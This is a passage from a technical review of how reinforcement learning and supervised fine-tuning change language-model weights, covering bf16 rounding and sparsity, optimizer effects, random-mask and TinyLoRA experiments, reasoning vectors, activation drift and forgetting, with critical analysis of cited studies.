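sine of the rotation angle ≤ size of the change / gap between neighbouring component strengths

This inequality explains why a small update leaves the principal directions nearly intact. But it applies to any small change, including one made by SFT, so it doesn't show that reinforcement learning avoids those directions.

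To support that claim, Zhu and colleagues examined individual weights. They rebuilt each matrix using only its strongest components and marked the largest entries in the rebuilt matrix as "principal weights". Reinforcement learning changed these less often than chance would predict, and small weights more often. Rounding could produce the same pattern without any steering, because a larger weight must move further before its stored value changes. Consistent with this, the overlap between changed weights and principal weights fell further when the team excluded principal weights that were small in the original matrix.

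They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, letting only half the weights in its main matrices change. The average score on four mathematics tests was 53.8% when only the principal half could change, 55.4% when only the other half could, and 57.4% when all could. This somewhat supports the theory, but if the principal weights are larger on average, rounding would also delay the effect of updates to them.

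Another experiment rotated or reordered parts of the matrices in two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base without changing the layers' outputs. After training, the changed positions in those layers overlapped with those from an ordinary run no more than chance would predict, while the overlap in the untouched layers remained high. Where changes appear therefore depends on how the pretrained weights are arranged, not only on what the model computes. But a rotation also alters which individual weights are small, so this experiment can't separate steering from rounding either.

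Zhu and colleagues give a good reason to doubt that rounding alone explains why most weights appear unchanged. The optimizer's fp32 copy of the weights accumulates small updates, so a weight that kept moving in one direction would eventually reach a new bf16 value. If its bf16 value is the same after thousands of steps, its net movement must have been small.

A small net movement could also occur without steering. Suppose the weight near 0.02 moves up or down by 10⁻⁶ at random at each step. After 3,000 steps, it will typically be about 55 steps' worth (the square root of 3,000) from where it started, which is less than the 61 needed to change its stored value. In this simple model, the stored value would be unchanged about 73% of the time. Real updates are not random in this way, but the calculation shows that high sparsity after a long run does not require a mechanism that protects particular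 weights.

### Changing the optimizer

If the share of changed weights indicated how much a model had learned, two runs that learned equally well should change similar numbers of weights. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) provide a test in *Do We Need Adam?*, which compares AdamW with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a simpler optimizer that moves each weight in proportion to its current gradient. SGD hardly moves weights with tiny gradients, whereas AdamW scales up their updates.

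After GRPO training on 35,000 mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B averaged 70.0% on six benchmarks when trained with SGD and 69.5% with AdamW, with answers of up to 8,000 tokens. But AdamW changed 8.70% of the weights, hundreds of times as many as SGD, which changed about 0.01%.

When the researchers added momentum to SGD, so that each update used an average of recent gradients, sparsity remained at 99.99%. When they used RMSProp, which rescales the gradients as AdamW does but has no momentum, sparsity was 86.47%. The rescaling therefore seems to account for most of the additional changes.

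With Qwen3-1.7B and the same length limit, however, SGD averaged 56.8%, lower than AdamW's 58.2%. Equal scores also don't prove that the models learned the same thing. Still, the Qwen3-8B result makes it unlikely that the gain required changing all the weights that AdamW changed. The fp32 updates are also dense partly because AdamW can move a weight noticeably even when its gradient is very small.

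The rank of the changes also depended on the optimizer, averaging 88% of the maximum with AdamW and 26% with SGD. Part of this difference follows from the number of weights changed. If SGD changed 0.01% of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, or about 1,700 entries, the rank of the change could not exceed 1,700. The nearly full rank in the original paper is therefore not a general property of reinforcement learning on language models.

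### Do the hidden updates matter?

An update that rounding removes has no immediate effect on the bf16 model, but the removed updates may have an important combined effect across billions of weights. Gao and Gao tested this on 64 knights-and-knaves puzzles. One training step at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ raised an fp32 model's accuracy from 17% to 84%, while the bf16 model stayed at 19% over three steps.

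A jump this large in one step is more likely to come from a change such as finishing answers or formatting them properly than from a new logical ability. Still, it shows that changes so small that rounding would erase each one can together have a large effect on behaviour.

Gao and Gao also replaced ordinary rounding with stochastic rounding, which chooses randomly between the two neighbouring bf16 values. If the fp32 weight lies a fifth of the way from one bf16 value to the next, it rounds up 20% of the time and down 80% of the time. The rounded weight equals the fp32 weight on average, so small updates affect the model from the start. They also computed the training loss on the rounded copy, because stochastic rounding alone made several runs collapse.

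In 25 pairs of runs, one run used ordinary rounding and the other used stochastic rounding or a related method that carries each rounding error forward. The newer methods were more than one point ahead in 18 pairs, within one point in six and behind in one, with an average advantage of 6.1 points. On zebra puzzles, which are logic puzzles about matching people to attributes, final accuracy averaged 57% with stochastic rounding and 33% with ordinary rounding. The models in these pairs had at most 4 billion parameters, and many of the tests used only one random seed, so the result is promising but needs confirmation on larger models.

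Stochastic rounding also makes a count of changed weights hard to interpret. If a weight stays fixed a fifth of the way between two adjacent bf16 values, its successive bf16 copies will still differ 32% of the time.

### What is real about the sparsity

For a released bf16 model, replacing the sparse set of changed entries in the starting model with their new values reproduces the trained model exactly, with no hidden fp32 updates missing. Miahi and Belilovsky used this to update a 7-billion-parameter model across the internet, sending about 108 megabytes per update instead of the full 14 gigabytes. The receiving machines reconstructed identical weights. A search for the cause of a gain in a bf16 model can therefore start from the changed entries alone.

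The same is not true of the optimizer's fp32 copy. Gao and Gao found that, after training with ordinary rounding, this copy could score 12 to 50 points lower than the bf16 copy, even though the bf16 weights are just the fp32 weights rounded.

Reinforcement learning also appears to change fewer weights than SFT, at least as researchers normally run them. Zhu and colleagues examined two models that started from Qwen3-14B-Base and reached similar scores in mathematics. Reinforcement learning had left 68.3% of the weights unchanged, while SFT had left 18.8% unchanged. Some of this gap probably comes from the learning rate. Miahi and Belilovsky note that reinforcement learning usually needs a lower rate than SFT, and their own runs became unstable above about 5 × 10⁻⁶.

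The consistency of the updates may also matter. Mukherjee and colleagues measured how well each new gradient agreed with the running average of earlier ones, on a scale from −1 to 1. The agreement was 0.997 in SFT and −0.007 in reinforcement learning. The weight near 0.02 reaches its next bf16 value in about 61 steps if successive updates agree, but typically takes about 61², or roughly 3,700, if their directions are random. This would make reinforcement learning change fewer weights than SFT even at the same learning rate, and it could be one way the data affects the count. However, the measurement comes from a narrow comparison, and nobody has yet shown that consistency accounts for the gap between released models.

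The share of weights that reinforcement learning changes depends on the number format, the learning rate, the optimizer and the length of training, even when the task is the same. The idea that it leaves most weights untouched and confines learning to a fixed share of the network is therefore an artefact of these settings. A model with 90% of its weights unchanged has not necessarily learned less than one with 40% unchanged, and may have trained for fewer steps.

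## Does a small weight change mean a narrow gain?

The share of weights that training changes is a poor guide to how much a model has learned. Experiments on the position and size of the changes also don't support the inference that a skill is narrow because training changed only a few weights. Nor do they support the opposite inference, that weights hold a general reasoning ability because separate runs change the same ones every time.

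### Do separate runs change the same weights?

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* measures how far two runs agree on which weights change. If A and B are the sets of weights that changed in each run, then:

overlap = (number of weights in both A and B) / (number of weights in A)

If the runs had nothing in common, a weight in A would belong to B only as often as any other weight does. The overlap expected by chance is therefore B's share of the whole model. The researchers found more than that in all three of their comparisons:

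| What differed between the runs | Overlap | Expected by chance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 60.5% | 36.7% | 1.65 |
| Training data | 26.7% | 14.6% | 1.83 |
| Seed, data and algorithm | 59.1% | 23.0% | 2.57 |

With different data, one run changed more weights than the other, so the percentage depends on which run comes first. Reversing the order gave 67.1%, against 36.7% by chance, which is the same ratio to chance as before.

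The first two comparisons used DPO, not RLVR, on an 8-billion-parameter model. One dataset was a general collection of better and worse answers, and the other paired correct mathematics solutions with incorrect ones. The last row compares a DPO model with a PRIME model, both trained from the same 7-billion-parameter model.

The researchers suggest that the pretrained model contains a partly transferable structure that different kinds of training reuse. The overlap doesn't seem to depend on what the model is learning, since two runs on the same data overlapped slightly less, relative to chance, than two runs on different data. This pattern could reflect a general ability that all training draws on, but a simpler explanation is that some weights could be easier to change whatever the task.

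Rounding alone could produce an overlap of this size, because a small weight reaches a new bf16 value after far fewer steps than a large one. Suppose half of a model's weights are small, and each run visibly changes a random 66% of them but only 7% of the larger half. Each run then changes 36.5% of all the weights. About 44% of the small weights (0.66²) and 0.5% of the large ones (0.07²) change in both runs, which is about 22% of all the weights. The overlap is 22 divided by 36.5, or about 60%, almost exactly the figure for different seeds. The 66% and 7% are illustrative, but the example shows that two runs could agree this much with nothing in common except their starting model.

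There is direct evidence that weight size matters. *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own answers and a teacher model gives feedback on every token. Across runs with different algorithms, teachers or data, the sets of changed weights overlapped 2.3 to 3.1 times as much as chance predicts. But the changes were also concentrated in small weights. In a typical matrix of one distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, the 10% of weights closest to zero accounted for about 37% of the changes, compared with 12% when the same model learned from fixed examples through SFT.

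Both papers calculate the overlap expected by chance as though every weight were equally likely to change. A stricter baseline would draw random weights of similar size, and overlap beyond that baseline would be more interesting.

### Training a random 1% of the weights

If one particular set of weights held the ability to reason, training a different set should work badly. Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) tested this in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*. They used GRPO to train a random 1% of the weights in each matrix, a selection called a mask, and froze the rest. Earlier experiments that retrained only the weights changed by a full run lacked this control.

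The models were Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the tasks were mathematics and sorting names alphabetically. The title alludes to the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large network contains a small subnetwork that can learn the task alone, if researchers can find it. With 20 different masks, nearly all the runs matched or beat full training, so almost every mask selected such a subnetwork.

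The masks all worked, even though they had very few weights in common. The Jaccard similarity between them (the number of weights in both divided by the number in either) was about 0.005, which is low because the masks were chosen at random. Scores held up with as little as 0.05% of the weights, then dropped sharply at 0.01%. The position of the weights mattered somewhat, since a random mask did better than an equally large set taken only from the first layer or only from the last.

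Adewuyi and colleagues explain the result by arguing that a small update affects a model's outputs through only a few combinations of weights. Suppose an output depends on the sum of 100 weights. Raising one weight by 1 has the same effect as raising all 100 by 0.01, so it hardly matters which of them training can adjust. On the sorting task, they estimated that about 44 combinations mattered in the smaller model. This makes the success of random masks plausible, but it doesn't explain where they fail. At 0.01%, the smaller model still had about 49,000 trainable weights, which seems ample for 44 combinations.

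The masked runs at 1% also needed a learning rate 100 times higher than full training, and they collapsed more often. All the tests used the same kind of task as the training, so masks with equal scores could still differ in how well their gains transfer to other kinds of task.

Yu and colleagues compared random masks with learned ones and found a modest advantage for the learned ones. After a full run of on-policy distillation, they returned to the starting model and trained only the weights that had visibly changed. They then did the same with an equally large random set. The best scores were:

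| Weights trained | AIME 2024 and 2025 (1.5-billion-parameter language model) | Geometry problems (3-billion-parameter vision-language model) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 35.52% | 55.72% |
| Those that changed in the full run | 35.10% | 54.24% |
| Random set of equal size | 32.92% | 52.30% |

The two AIME years contain only 60 problems, so a gap of 2.2 points is little more than one problem. But the geometry test gives the same order, which makes it less likely that the difference is noise. Yu and colleagues conclude that the choice of weights matters, not only their number.

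The two papers may conflict less than they seem to. Yu and colleagues kept the training settings of the full run. With those settings, many of the larger weights in a random mask may never reach a new bf16 value, so fewer weights can affect the model. Adewuyi and colleagues used a much higher learning rate, which would remove most of this disadvantage. If this is right, a learned mask marks the weights that are easy to change at a given learning rate, not necessarily those that hold a reasoning skill. A random mask of weights similar in size to those in the learned mask would test this explanation.

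### Same weights, different directions

Even if two runs changed exactly the same weights, they might have changed them in different ways. An update can be treated as a long list of changes, one for each weight. Cosine similarity measures whether two such lists point in the same direction:

cosine similarity = (sum of the products of matching changes) / (length of update 1 × length of update 2)

Cosine similarity is 1 for updates in the same direction, −1 for opposite directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Suppose two runs each change the same four weights, one by (+1, +1, −1, −1) and the other by (+1, −1, +1, −1). Multiplying the changes weight by weight gives +1, −1, −1 and +1, which add up to zero, so the updates are perpendicular even though their positions overlap completely.

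*Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares two pairs of released models trained by reinforcement learning, one pair with 1.5 billion parameters and the other with 7 billion. The models in each pair started from the same weights. In nearly every layer, the cosine similarity between the two models' weight updates was close to zero. The team concludes that separate runs find different shortcuts through the space of weights and don't converge on shared directions.

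This caused problems when they tried model merging, which combines the weights of two trained models to try to keep the abilities of both. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, standard merging methods left the reinforcement learning models below the average of their two parents. The same methods improved a pair of SFT models, although those parents were weaker at the task and so had more room to improve. Wu and colleagues also developed a merging method that resolves conflicts where the updates overlap. It worked substantially better, which suggests that the two sets of changes are not simply incompatible.

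All four models trained on mathematics, so the low similarity between their updates doesn't show that they learned different skills. The updates could also share a useful change. Suppose each update contains the same useful component, a tenth as long as the whole update, and the rest is random movement. The cosine similarity between two updates would then be only 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01, even if that component produced the entire gain. Reinforcement learning updates may well contain a lot of random movement, because successive gradients are barely aligned.

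A result from Yu and colleagues fits this possibility. They rebuilt a distillation update from only the strongest 1% of its components, rescaled to the update's original length, and the model kept its reasoning gains. When they did the same with an SFT update, the gains disappeared. Much of the distillation update was apparently unnecessary for the gains, so comparing whole updates could hide agreement between the parts that produce them.

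### How few numbers can training adjust?

We can infer little about which skill a model practised from the share of its weights that changed. Wu and colleagues list three models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics from the same 7-billion-parameter starting point, and their shares of unchanged weights ranged from 46.5% to 85.7%. In the 1.5-billion-parameter group, a coding model and one of the mathematics models had almost the same share of unchanged weights (70.3% and 70.9%).

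Another way to measure the size of a change is to count the numbers that training can adjust. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, reduced this count with TinyLoRA, an extreme form of LoRA. It modifies a weight matrix W as follows:

new W = W + U Σ (v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ) Vᵀ

U, Σ and V describe the strongest components of the original matrix, and each P is a fixed random matrix. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ, which many matrices can share.

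With GRPO on GSM8K, 13 trained numbers raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91%, and 120 raised it to 95%. SFT reached only 83% and 84% with the same budgets. Morris and colleagues then trained the model on harder problems and tested it on six mathematics benchmarks, including these three:

| Numbers trained | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 64.6% | 3.3% | 40.3% |
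| 13 | 91.8% | 74.6% | 16.0% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 92.2% | 76.6% | 16.7% | 53.2% |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7% | 78.2% | 20.0% | 55.2% |

Training just 13 numbers produced about two-thirds of the average gain from full training. Each number multiplies a whole matrix, so adjusting one can change nearly every weight in all the matrices that share it. The size of the update therefore depends on whether we count trained numbers or changed weights.

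The small number of parameters does limit what training can have stored. In bf16, 13 numbers take up 26 bytes (208 bits), far too few to record the answers to GSM8K's 7,500 training problems, so they must work mostly by making better use of what the model could already do. Morris and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning needs so little capacity because a right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit of information per attempt. SFT, by contrast, pushes the model to reproduce every token of a solution, including details that don't matter.

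The gain could come from careful reasoning or from something more superficial. The untrained model scored 76% on GSM8K in one experiment and 88.2% in the other, which took its baseline from earlier work. Changing the test conditions therefore shifted the score by about 12 points, nearly as much as the 15-point gain in the first experiment. The rise on AIME, from one problem in 30 to nearly five, is harder to dismiss. But all the benchmarks were in mathematics, so the experiment can't show whether the gain was general.

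### What a generalisation bound guarantees

If an update is too small to store the training answers, the skill it adds should also work on new problems. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, turn this idea into a guarantee. Leaving out some smaller terms, it is:

accuracy on new problems ≥ accuracy on training problems − √(C × ln 2 / 2m)

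C is the number of bits needed to describe the update, and m is the number of training problems. There are at most 2^C updates of C bits. If m is large enough, there is a 95% probability that none of them does well on the training problems by luck.

The researchers first trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with ordinary LoRA in each of four domains. They then distilled each result into a TinyLoRA student with 3,984 trained numbers and rounded every number to one of five values. The mathematics update took 7,726 bits and the training set had 456,285 problems, so the formula gives a penalty of 7.7 percentage points. Smaller terms raise it to about 11. An update with 3 million 16-bit numbers, about the minimum for ordinary LoRA on an 8-billion-parameter model, would have a penalty of roughly 600 points, which would make the guarantee worthless.

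Across the four domains, the guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above the base model's accuracy and 6 to 11 points below the student's measured accuracy. This is strong evidence that the students had not just memorised their training problems.

The guarantee covers only new problems from the same source as the training problems. A random sample of mathematics problems supports conclusions about other problems in the same collection, but not about database queries. The researchers state this limit. To get a guarantee for a different domain, they need to test the student on problems from that domain, and the formula for that guarantee no longer includes the size of the update.

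In their own tests, two updates of similar size transferred very differently. The update from training on SQL, a language for querying databases, took 7,987 bits, slightly more than the mathematics update. The mathematics student did better than the base model in all three other domains, with guaranteed gains of up to 25.9 points, but the SQL student's guaranteed accuracy in mathematics was 4.0 points below the base model's. Each guarantee subtracts a margin of about 2.4 points from the measured score, so the actual loss was probably smaller.

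Formatting may explain some of this contrast. The largest gain was on general-knowledge questions, where the grader accepted only answers in a box, the same format that mathematics training rewarded. If so, that is another reason not to infer the breadth of a gain from the size of the weight change, because a formatting habit takes very few bits to describe.

### Moving the change to another model

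If a weight change contains a reusable skill, it might also improve a model that never had the training. Zbeeb, Hammoud and Ghanem (2025), in *Reasoning Vectors*, took two released Qwen2.5 models that had trained on GSM8K, one with SFT and one with GRPO, and subtracted their weights:

reasoning vector = weights after GRPO − weights after SFT

They added this vector to the standard Qwen2.5-Instruct model of the same size, without further training. They also tested the combined model with the instruction "Think step by step". The scores, in percent, were:

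| Benchmark | 1.5B: original | 1.5B: with vector | 1.5B: vector and instruction | 7B: original | 7B: with vector | 7B: vector and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 45.1 | 47.7 | 50.0 | 55.3 | 58.9 | 60.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 54.9 | 57.1 | 59.2 | 76.8 | 79.3 | 80.5 |
| HumanEval+ (the same, with stricter tests) | 51.2 | 51.7 | 54.3 | 71.3 | 74.5 | 75.0 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 25.6 | 27.1 | 27.2 | 39.6 | 38.1 | 41.3 |
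| BigBenchHard (logic and other multi-step tasks) | 6.7 | 16.9 | 19.0 | 27.3 | 28.2 | 28.7 |

The vector alone raised nine of the ten scores, usually by less than four points. Programming improved even though the vector came from mathematics training. A vector from reinforcement learning on code also raised the score on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, by 2.1 points.

These results are encouraging but uncertain. Each score comes from a single run, and HumanEval has only 164 problems, so a gain of 2.5 points is about four problems. The columns with the instruction combine the effects of the vector and the instruction, since the original model was tested without the instruction. The largest gain, on BigBenchHard, could come from answer formatting because the starting score was so low, and it almost vanished in the larger model. Test conditions also seem to affect scores more than the vector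 does. Zbeeb and colleagues report a starting score of 55.3% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, while Morris and colleagues report 76% and 88.2% for the same model.

Zbeeb and colleagues also subtracted the vector from the smaller model, and its GSM8K score fell to 33.4%. They take this as evidence that the vector contributes to reasoning. But changing billions of weights in an arbitrary direction can also damage the model, so the test needs a comparison with a random vector of the same size.

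The vector's contents are also uncertain, because the paper describes the GRPO model in one place as a counterpart to the SFT model and in another as having had further training. If GRPO training started from the SFT model, the vector is the change made by reinforcement learning. If both models were trained separately from the same base model, adding the vector also reverses the changes that SFT made.

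The vector worked and merging failed, but these results don't necessarily conflict. Averaging two models keeps only half of each update, and adding only half of the reasoning vector also gave a smaller gain (47.2% on GSM8K with the instruction, compared with 50.0% for the full vector).

A weight change that works in several models can still be narrow, since it might improve only arithmetic in all of them. Here the evidence of breadth comes from the programming scores, which are an ordinary transfer test. The vector adds some causal evidence, because copying the weight change was enough to raise scores in both domains. But the vector covers the whole network, and different parts of it may have helped with arithmetic and programming.

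### What size and position can show about breadth

If an update can be described in a few bytes, that is good evidence against the narrowest kind of gain, in which the model has only memorised its training problems. It doesn't show whether the gain extends to other domains. Such a small update might make a model check each step, which would help in many domains, or make it put its final answer in a box, which would help only with certain graders. The size of a large update doesn't show how wide the gain is either. SFT usually changes most of a model's weights, yet Ren and colleagues obtained wide gains with it.

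Knowing which weights changed is most useful for deciding where to intervene. If a mathematics run and a coding run change more of the same weights than weight size alone would predict, researchers could try resetting those shared weights first, and reset other weights of similar size as a control.

Such a reset could still miss a general gain, because the success of random masks suggests that a model can learn the same thing through many different sets of weights. Two runs might strengthen the same computation by changing different weights, or by moving the same weights in different directions. Researchers have to compare the models' activations to find such a similarity.

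## Do shifts in a model's activations track transfer?

Researchers can compare activations simply by running a model on the same questions before and after training and measuring how far the activations have moved. If that distance predicted transfer, they could estimate how general a gain is without testing every domain. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured both in the same models in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, so their results can be used to check whether distance tracks transfer.

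### A survey of released models

Huan and colleagues tested more than 20 open models on three groups of four benchmarks. The first group was mathematics. The second, "other reasoning", covered programming, science, planning and medical exam questions. The third, "non-reasoning", covered questions about a passage (CoQA), common sense about time (MC-TACO), following precise instructions (IFEval) and telling facts from fabrications (HaluEval). They summarised transfer in an index:

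gain in a group = average over its benchmarks of (new score − old score) / old score

transferability index = 100 × gain in the group / gain in mathematics

An index of 50 means the relative gain was half as large as in mathematics, and a negative index means scores fell. On the non-reasoning group, the index was negative for all nine SFT models with a published index and positive for five of the six reinforcement learning models. The two methods differed less on the other-reasoning group, where eight of the nine SFT models also had a positive index.

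The starting models explain some of this. Seven of the nine SFT models began as instruction-tuned models, whose scores had more room to fall, whereas all six reinforcement learning models began as base models. On IFEval, for example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct starts at 80.0% and the base version at 47.4%.

The index also exaggerates small changes to low scores. The highest non-reasoning index in the survey, 104.5, belongs to a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning. Its CoQA score rose from 0.3% to 1.3% and its HaluEval score from 1.1% to 2.1%, but its other two scores fell slightly and its average on the four benchmarks didn't rise.

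### The same mathematics problems, taught in two ways

The controlled experiment is more informative. Huan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems, once with GRPO and twice with SFT. The SFT solutions came from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, and the researchers kept only those with correct final answers. One SFT run used solutions from the teacher's "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, and the other used its ordinary mode. The scores, in percent, were:

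| Benchmark | Base | SFT, thinking | SFT, ordinary | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 32.3 | 53.8 |
| GPQA (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 35.0 | 40.2 |
| CoQA | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
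| MC-TACO | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
| IFEval | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

Reinforcement learning raised every score. SFT on thinking solutions improved mathematics nearly as much and also improved science and planning, but the other six scores fell. Later papers attribute part of the difference between the two methods to how researchers ran the SFT.

The published index for other reasoning is 79.6 for reinforcement learning and 68.6 for thinking SFT. The formula uses each of the four mathematics scores separately, not the average shown in the table. Applied to the paper's individual scores, it gives about 84 for reinforcement learning and 86 for thinking SFT, so by this measure thinking SFT did just as well. Planning dominates both figures because its starting score was very low. Without planning, the index is about 15 for reinforcement learning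 and roughly zero for thinking SFT. The ordinary SFT model has an index of 741.5, mainly because the formula divides by the gain in mathematics, which was very small for that model.

The collapse in non-reasoning scores may not mean that the SFT models lost the underlying abilities. Guessing on HaluEval should score about 50%, so a score of 2.3% suggests that the grader couldn't find a usable answer in most responses. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asked for a resignation email and told the model to repeat the request before writing anything else. The reinforcement learning model did so, but the SFT model started reasoning about the request, then got stuck repeating the same thoughts for thousands of tokens. Reasoning aloud in response to every prompt could lower many of these scores even if the model still had the abilities being tested.

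### How to measure the shift

To look for an internal cause, Huan and colleagues used principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most. Their calculation has four steps:

1. Run both models on the same questions and record the hidden states, the vectors of activations at each layer.
2. In each layer, find the two directions along which the hidden states vary most.
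3. Average each model's positions along those two directions, first over the questions and then over the layers. This gives one central point per model.
4. Measure the straight-line distance between the two points.

If the trained model's centre is 4 units from the base model's along the first direction and 3 units along the second, the shift is √(4² + 3²) = 5. This distance means little unless both models were measured along the same directions, and the paper's notation leaves unclear whether they were.

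The table below gives each model's shift from Qwen3-14B-Base and its average non-reasoning score. The base model averaged 45.7%. The last row is Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, which had broad instruction training and answered in its ordinary mode.

| Model | Shift, mathematics | Shift, other reasoning | Shift, non-reasoning | Non-reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 8.5 | 3.5 | 36.9 | 53.2% |
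| SFT, thinking | 19.2 | 6.7 | 38.2 | 21.1% |
| SFT, ordinary | 21.4 | 10.9 | 113.7 | 29.0% |
| Alibaba's Qwen3-14B | 40.4 | 13.9 | 129.8 | 70.1% |

Reinforcement learning moved the centre least on all three groups, and Huan and colleagues conclude that it transfers better because it keeps the model's internal structure stable. The non-reasoning results don't fit this explanation well. Reinforcement learning and thinking SFT moved the centre by almost the same amount, but the average score rose by 7.5 points after reinforcement learning and fell by 24.6 after thinking SFT. Ordinary SFT moved the centre about three times as far as thinking SFT but lowered the score less. The centre moved furthest in Alibaba's model, which had the best score.

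The survey contains similar cases. S1.1-32B and LIMO-32B, both SFT models built on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, shifted by 7.5 on non-reasoning tasks, but S1.1 lost 17.0 points on average and LIMO only 3.3. DAPO-Qwen-32B, a reinforcement learning model, shifted by 1.1, yet its IFEval score fell from 83.8% to 59.8%. The shift doesn't reliably track the gain on the trained subject either. On mathematics questions, S1.1 shifted by 2.4 and LIMO by 15.7, but their scores on the 2024 AIME rose by nearly the same amount, from 16.7% to 59.0% for S1.1 and 56.7% for LIMO.

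Part of the problem is that the measure keeps only two of a hidden state's thousands of dimensions. If training moves half the questions 10 units one way and the other half 10 units the opposite way, the centre doesn't move. The distance also ignores direction, so a shift that helps the later layers counts the same as one that disrupts them.

### How far the outputs move

The researchers also compared the models' outputs. The KL divergence between a base model and a trained one, for a single next token, is:

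KL(base, trained) = sum over all tokens of p_base × ln(p_base / p_trained)

It is zero when each token has the same probability under both models, and it grows as the trained model gives lower probabilities to tokens that the base model favoured. Swapping the models generally gives a different number.

Suppose the base model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 50% of the time. Training turns it into model A, which is right 80% of the time, or model B, which is right 20% of the time. For model A:

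KL = 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.8) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.2) ≈ 0.22

Model B has the same two terms in the opposite order, so its KL divergence is also 0.22. The two models are equally far from the base model, but A gained 30 points and B lost 30.

In Huan and colleagues' controlled experiment, the reinforcement learning model had a KL divergence from the base model of 0.084 on MATH500 and 0.019 on IFEval, compared with 0.372 and 0.283 for the ordinary SFT model. They also checked how highly the base model ranked each token that a trained model wrote. A token that is the trained model's first choice and the base model's third has a rank shift of 2. The average rank shift was 0.98 for reinforcement learning and 10.6 for ordinary SFT.

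On one algebra puzzle, 15 tokens changed rank in the reinforcement learning model's answer and 390 in the thinking SFT model's. Many of the 390 were words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". The SFT answer was also far longer, so the raw counts overstate the difference between the models, but the averages don't.

### Keeping an old ability and spreading a new one

These measurements are better suited to showing what training did not change. If a model's outputs on a set of questions have hardly changed, its score on them should hardly change either. This held on IFEval, where reinforcement learning produced very little drift and the score went from 69.2% to 70.0%.

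That is evidence that mathematics training did not damage the ability to follow instructions, but not that anything learned in mathematics spread to instruction-following. Less drift does not always mean more transfer. If a model's KL divergence from the base model were exactly zero on logic problems, its expected logic score would equal the base model's, and transfer to logic would be zero.

A small shift can accompany a real gain. The reinforcement learning model's activations moved by only 3.5 on the other-reasoning group, but its programming score rose by 10.9 points. Researchers still need the transfer test because the size of the shift doesn't distinguish this case from one in which the score stays flat.

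The index also obscures whether reinforcement learning raised scores or SFT lowered them, since either can make the average across many benchmarks higher for reinforcement learning. On IFEval, nearly all of the 27.7-point difference between reinforcement learning and thinking SFT comes from a drop in the SFT model's score.

### Does drift explain forgetting?

Drift might explain why old skills disappear, even if it can't show that a skill has spread. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that forgetting depends on the KL divergence between the base and trained models, measured on the new task. In their account, models forget less under reinforcement learning because on-policy training tends towards the solution closest to the base model, while SFT can move the model much further away.

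Much of their evidence comes from a small image network, which they could train many times. They first trained it to classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They then trained it on the digits alone, accepting any even number for an even digit and any odd number for an odd one, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. A curve based on KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, whether the training was SFT or reinforcement learning. The overall change in activations accounted for only 52% to 55%, and the change in weights for 34% to 58%, depending on the measure.

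The researchers also identified the set of correct labels that would keep the network closest to its starting point. A network trained on those labels with SFT forgot even less than one trained with reinforcement learning, which is good evidence that the choice of target matters more than the algorithm. In language models, the KL curve accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting, which is still a strong relationship, though other causes may explain the rest.

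Other results suggest that the amount of drift alone doesn't predict how much of its earlier performance a model retains. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) compares an SFT run with an on-policy distillation run. The drift was almost identical (0.01093 and 0.01092), but the SFT model retained 83% of its earlier performance and the distilled model 95%. The experiment was small and used a measure of distance between output distributions other than KL divergence, so it doesn't directly contradict Shenfeld and colleagues.

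Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, looked for the explanation in circuits, the sets of components that causally contribute to an answer. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on chemistry questions and studied its attention heads, the parts of each layer that carry information from one token to another. To find a circuit, they took a question and an altered version of it, for example one with the answer options swapped, and mixed each head's activations from the two:

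mixed activation = (1 − m) × activation on the original + m × activation on the altered version

They then searched for values of m that made the model give the altered version's answer while replacing as few heads as possible. The heads with m near 1 form the circuit.

| Model | Heads in the circuit | Share of all heads | Share of the base circuit still included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 297 | 51.6% | 100% |
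| SFT | about 265 | 46.0% | 52% |
| Reinforcement learning | about 296 | 51.4% | 68% |

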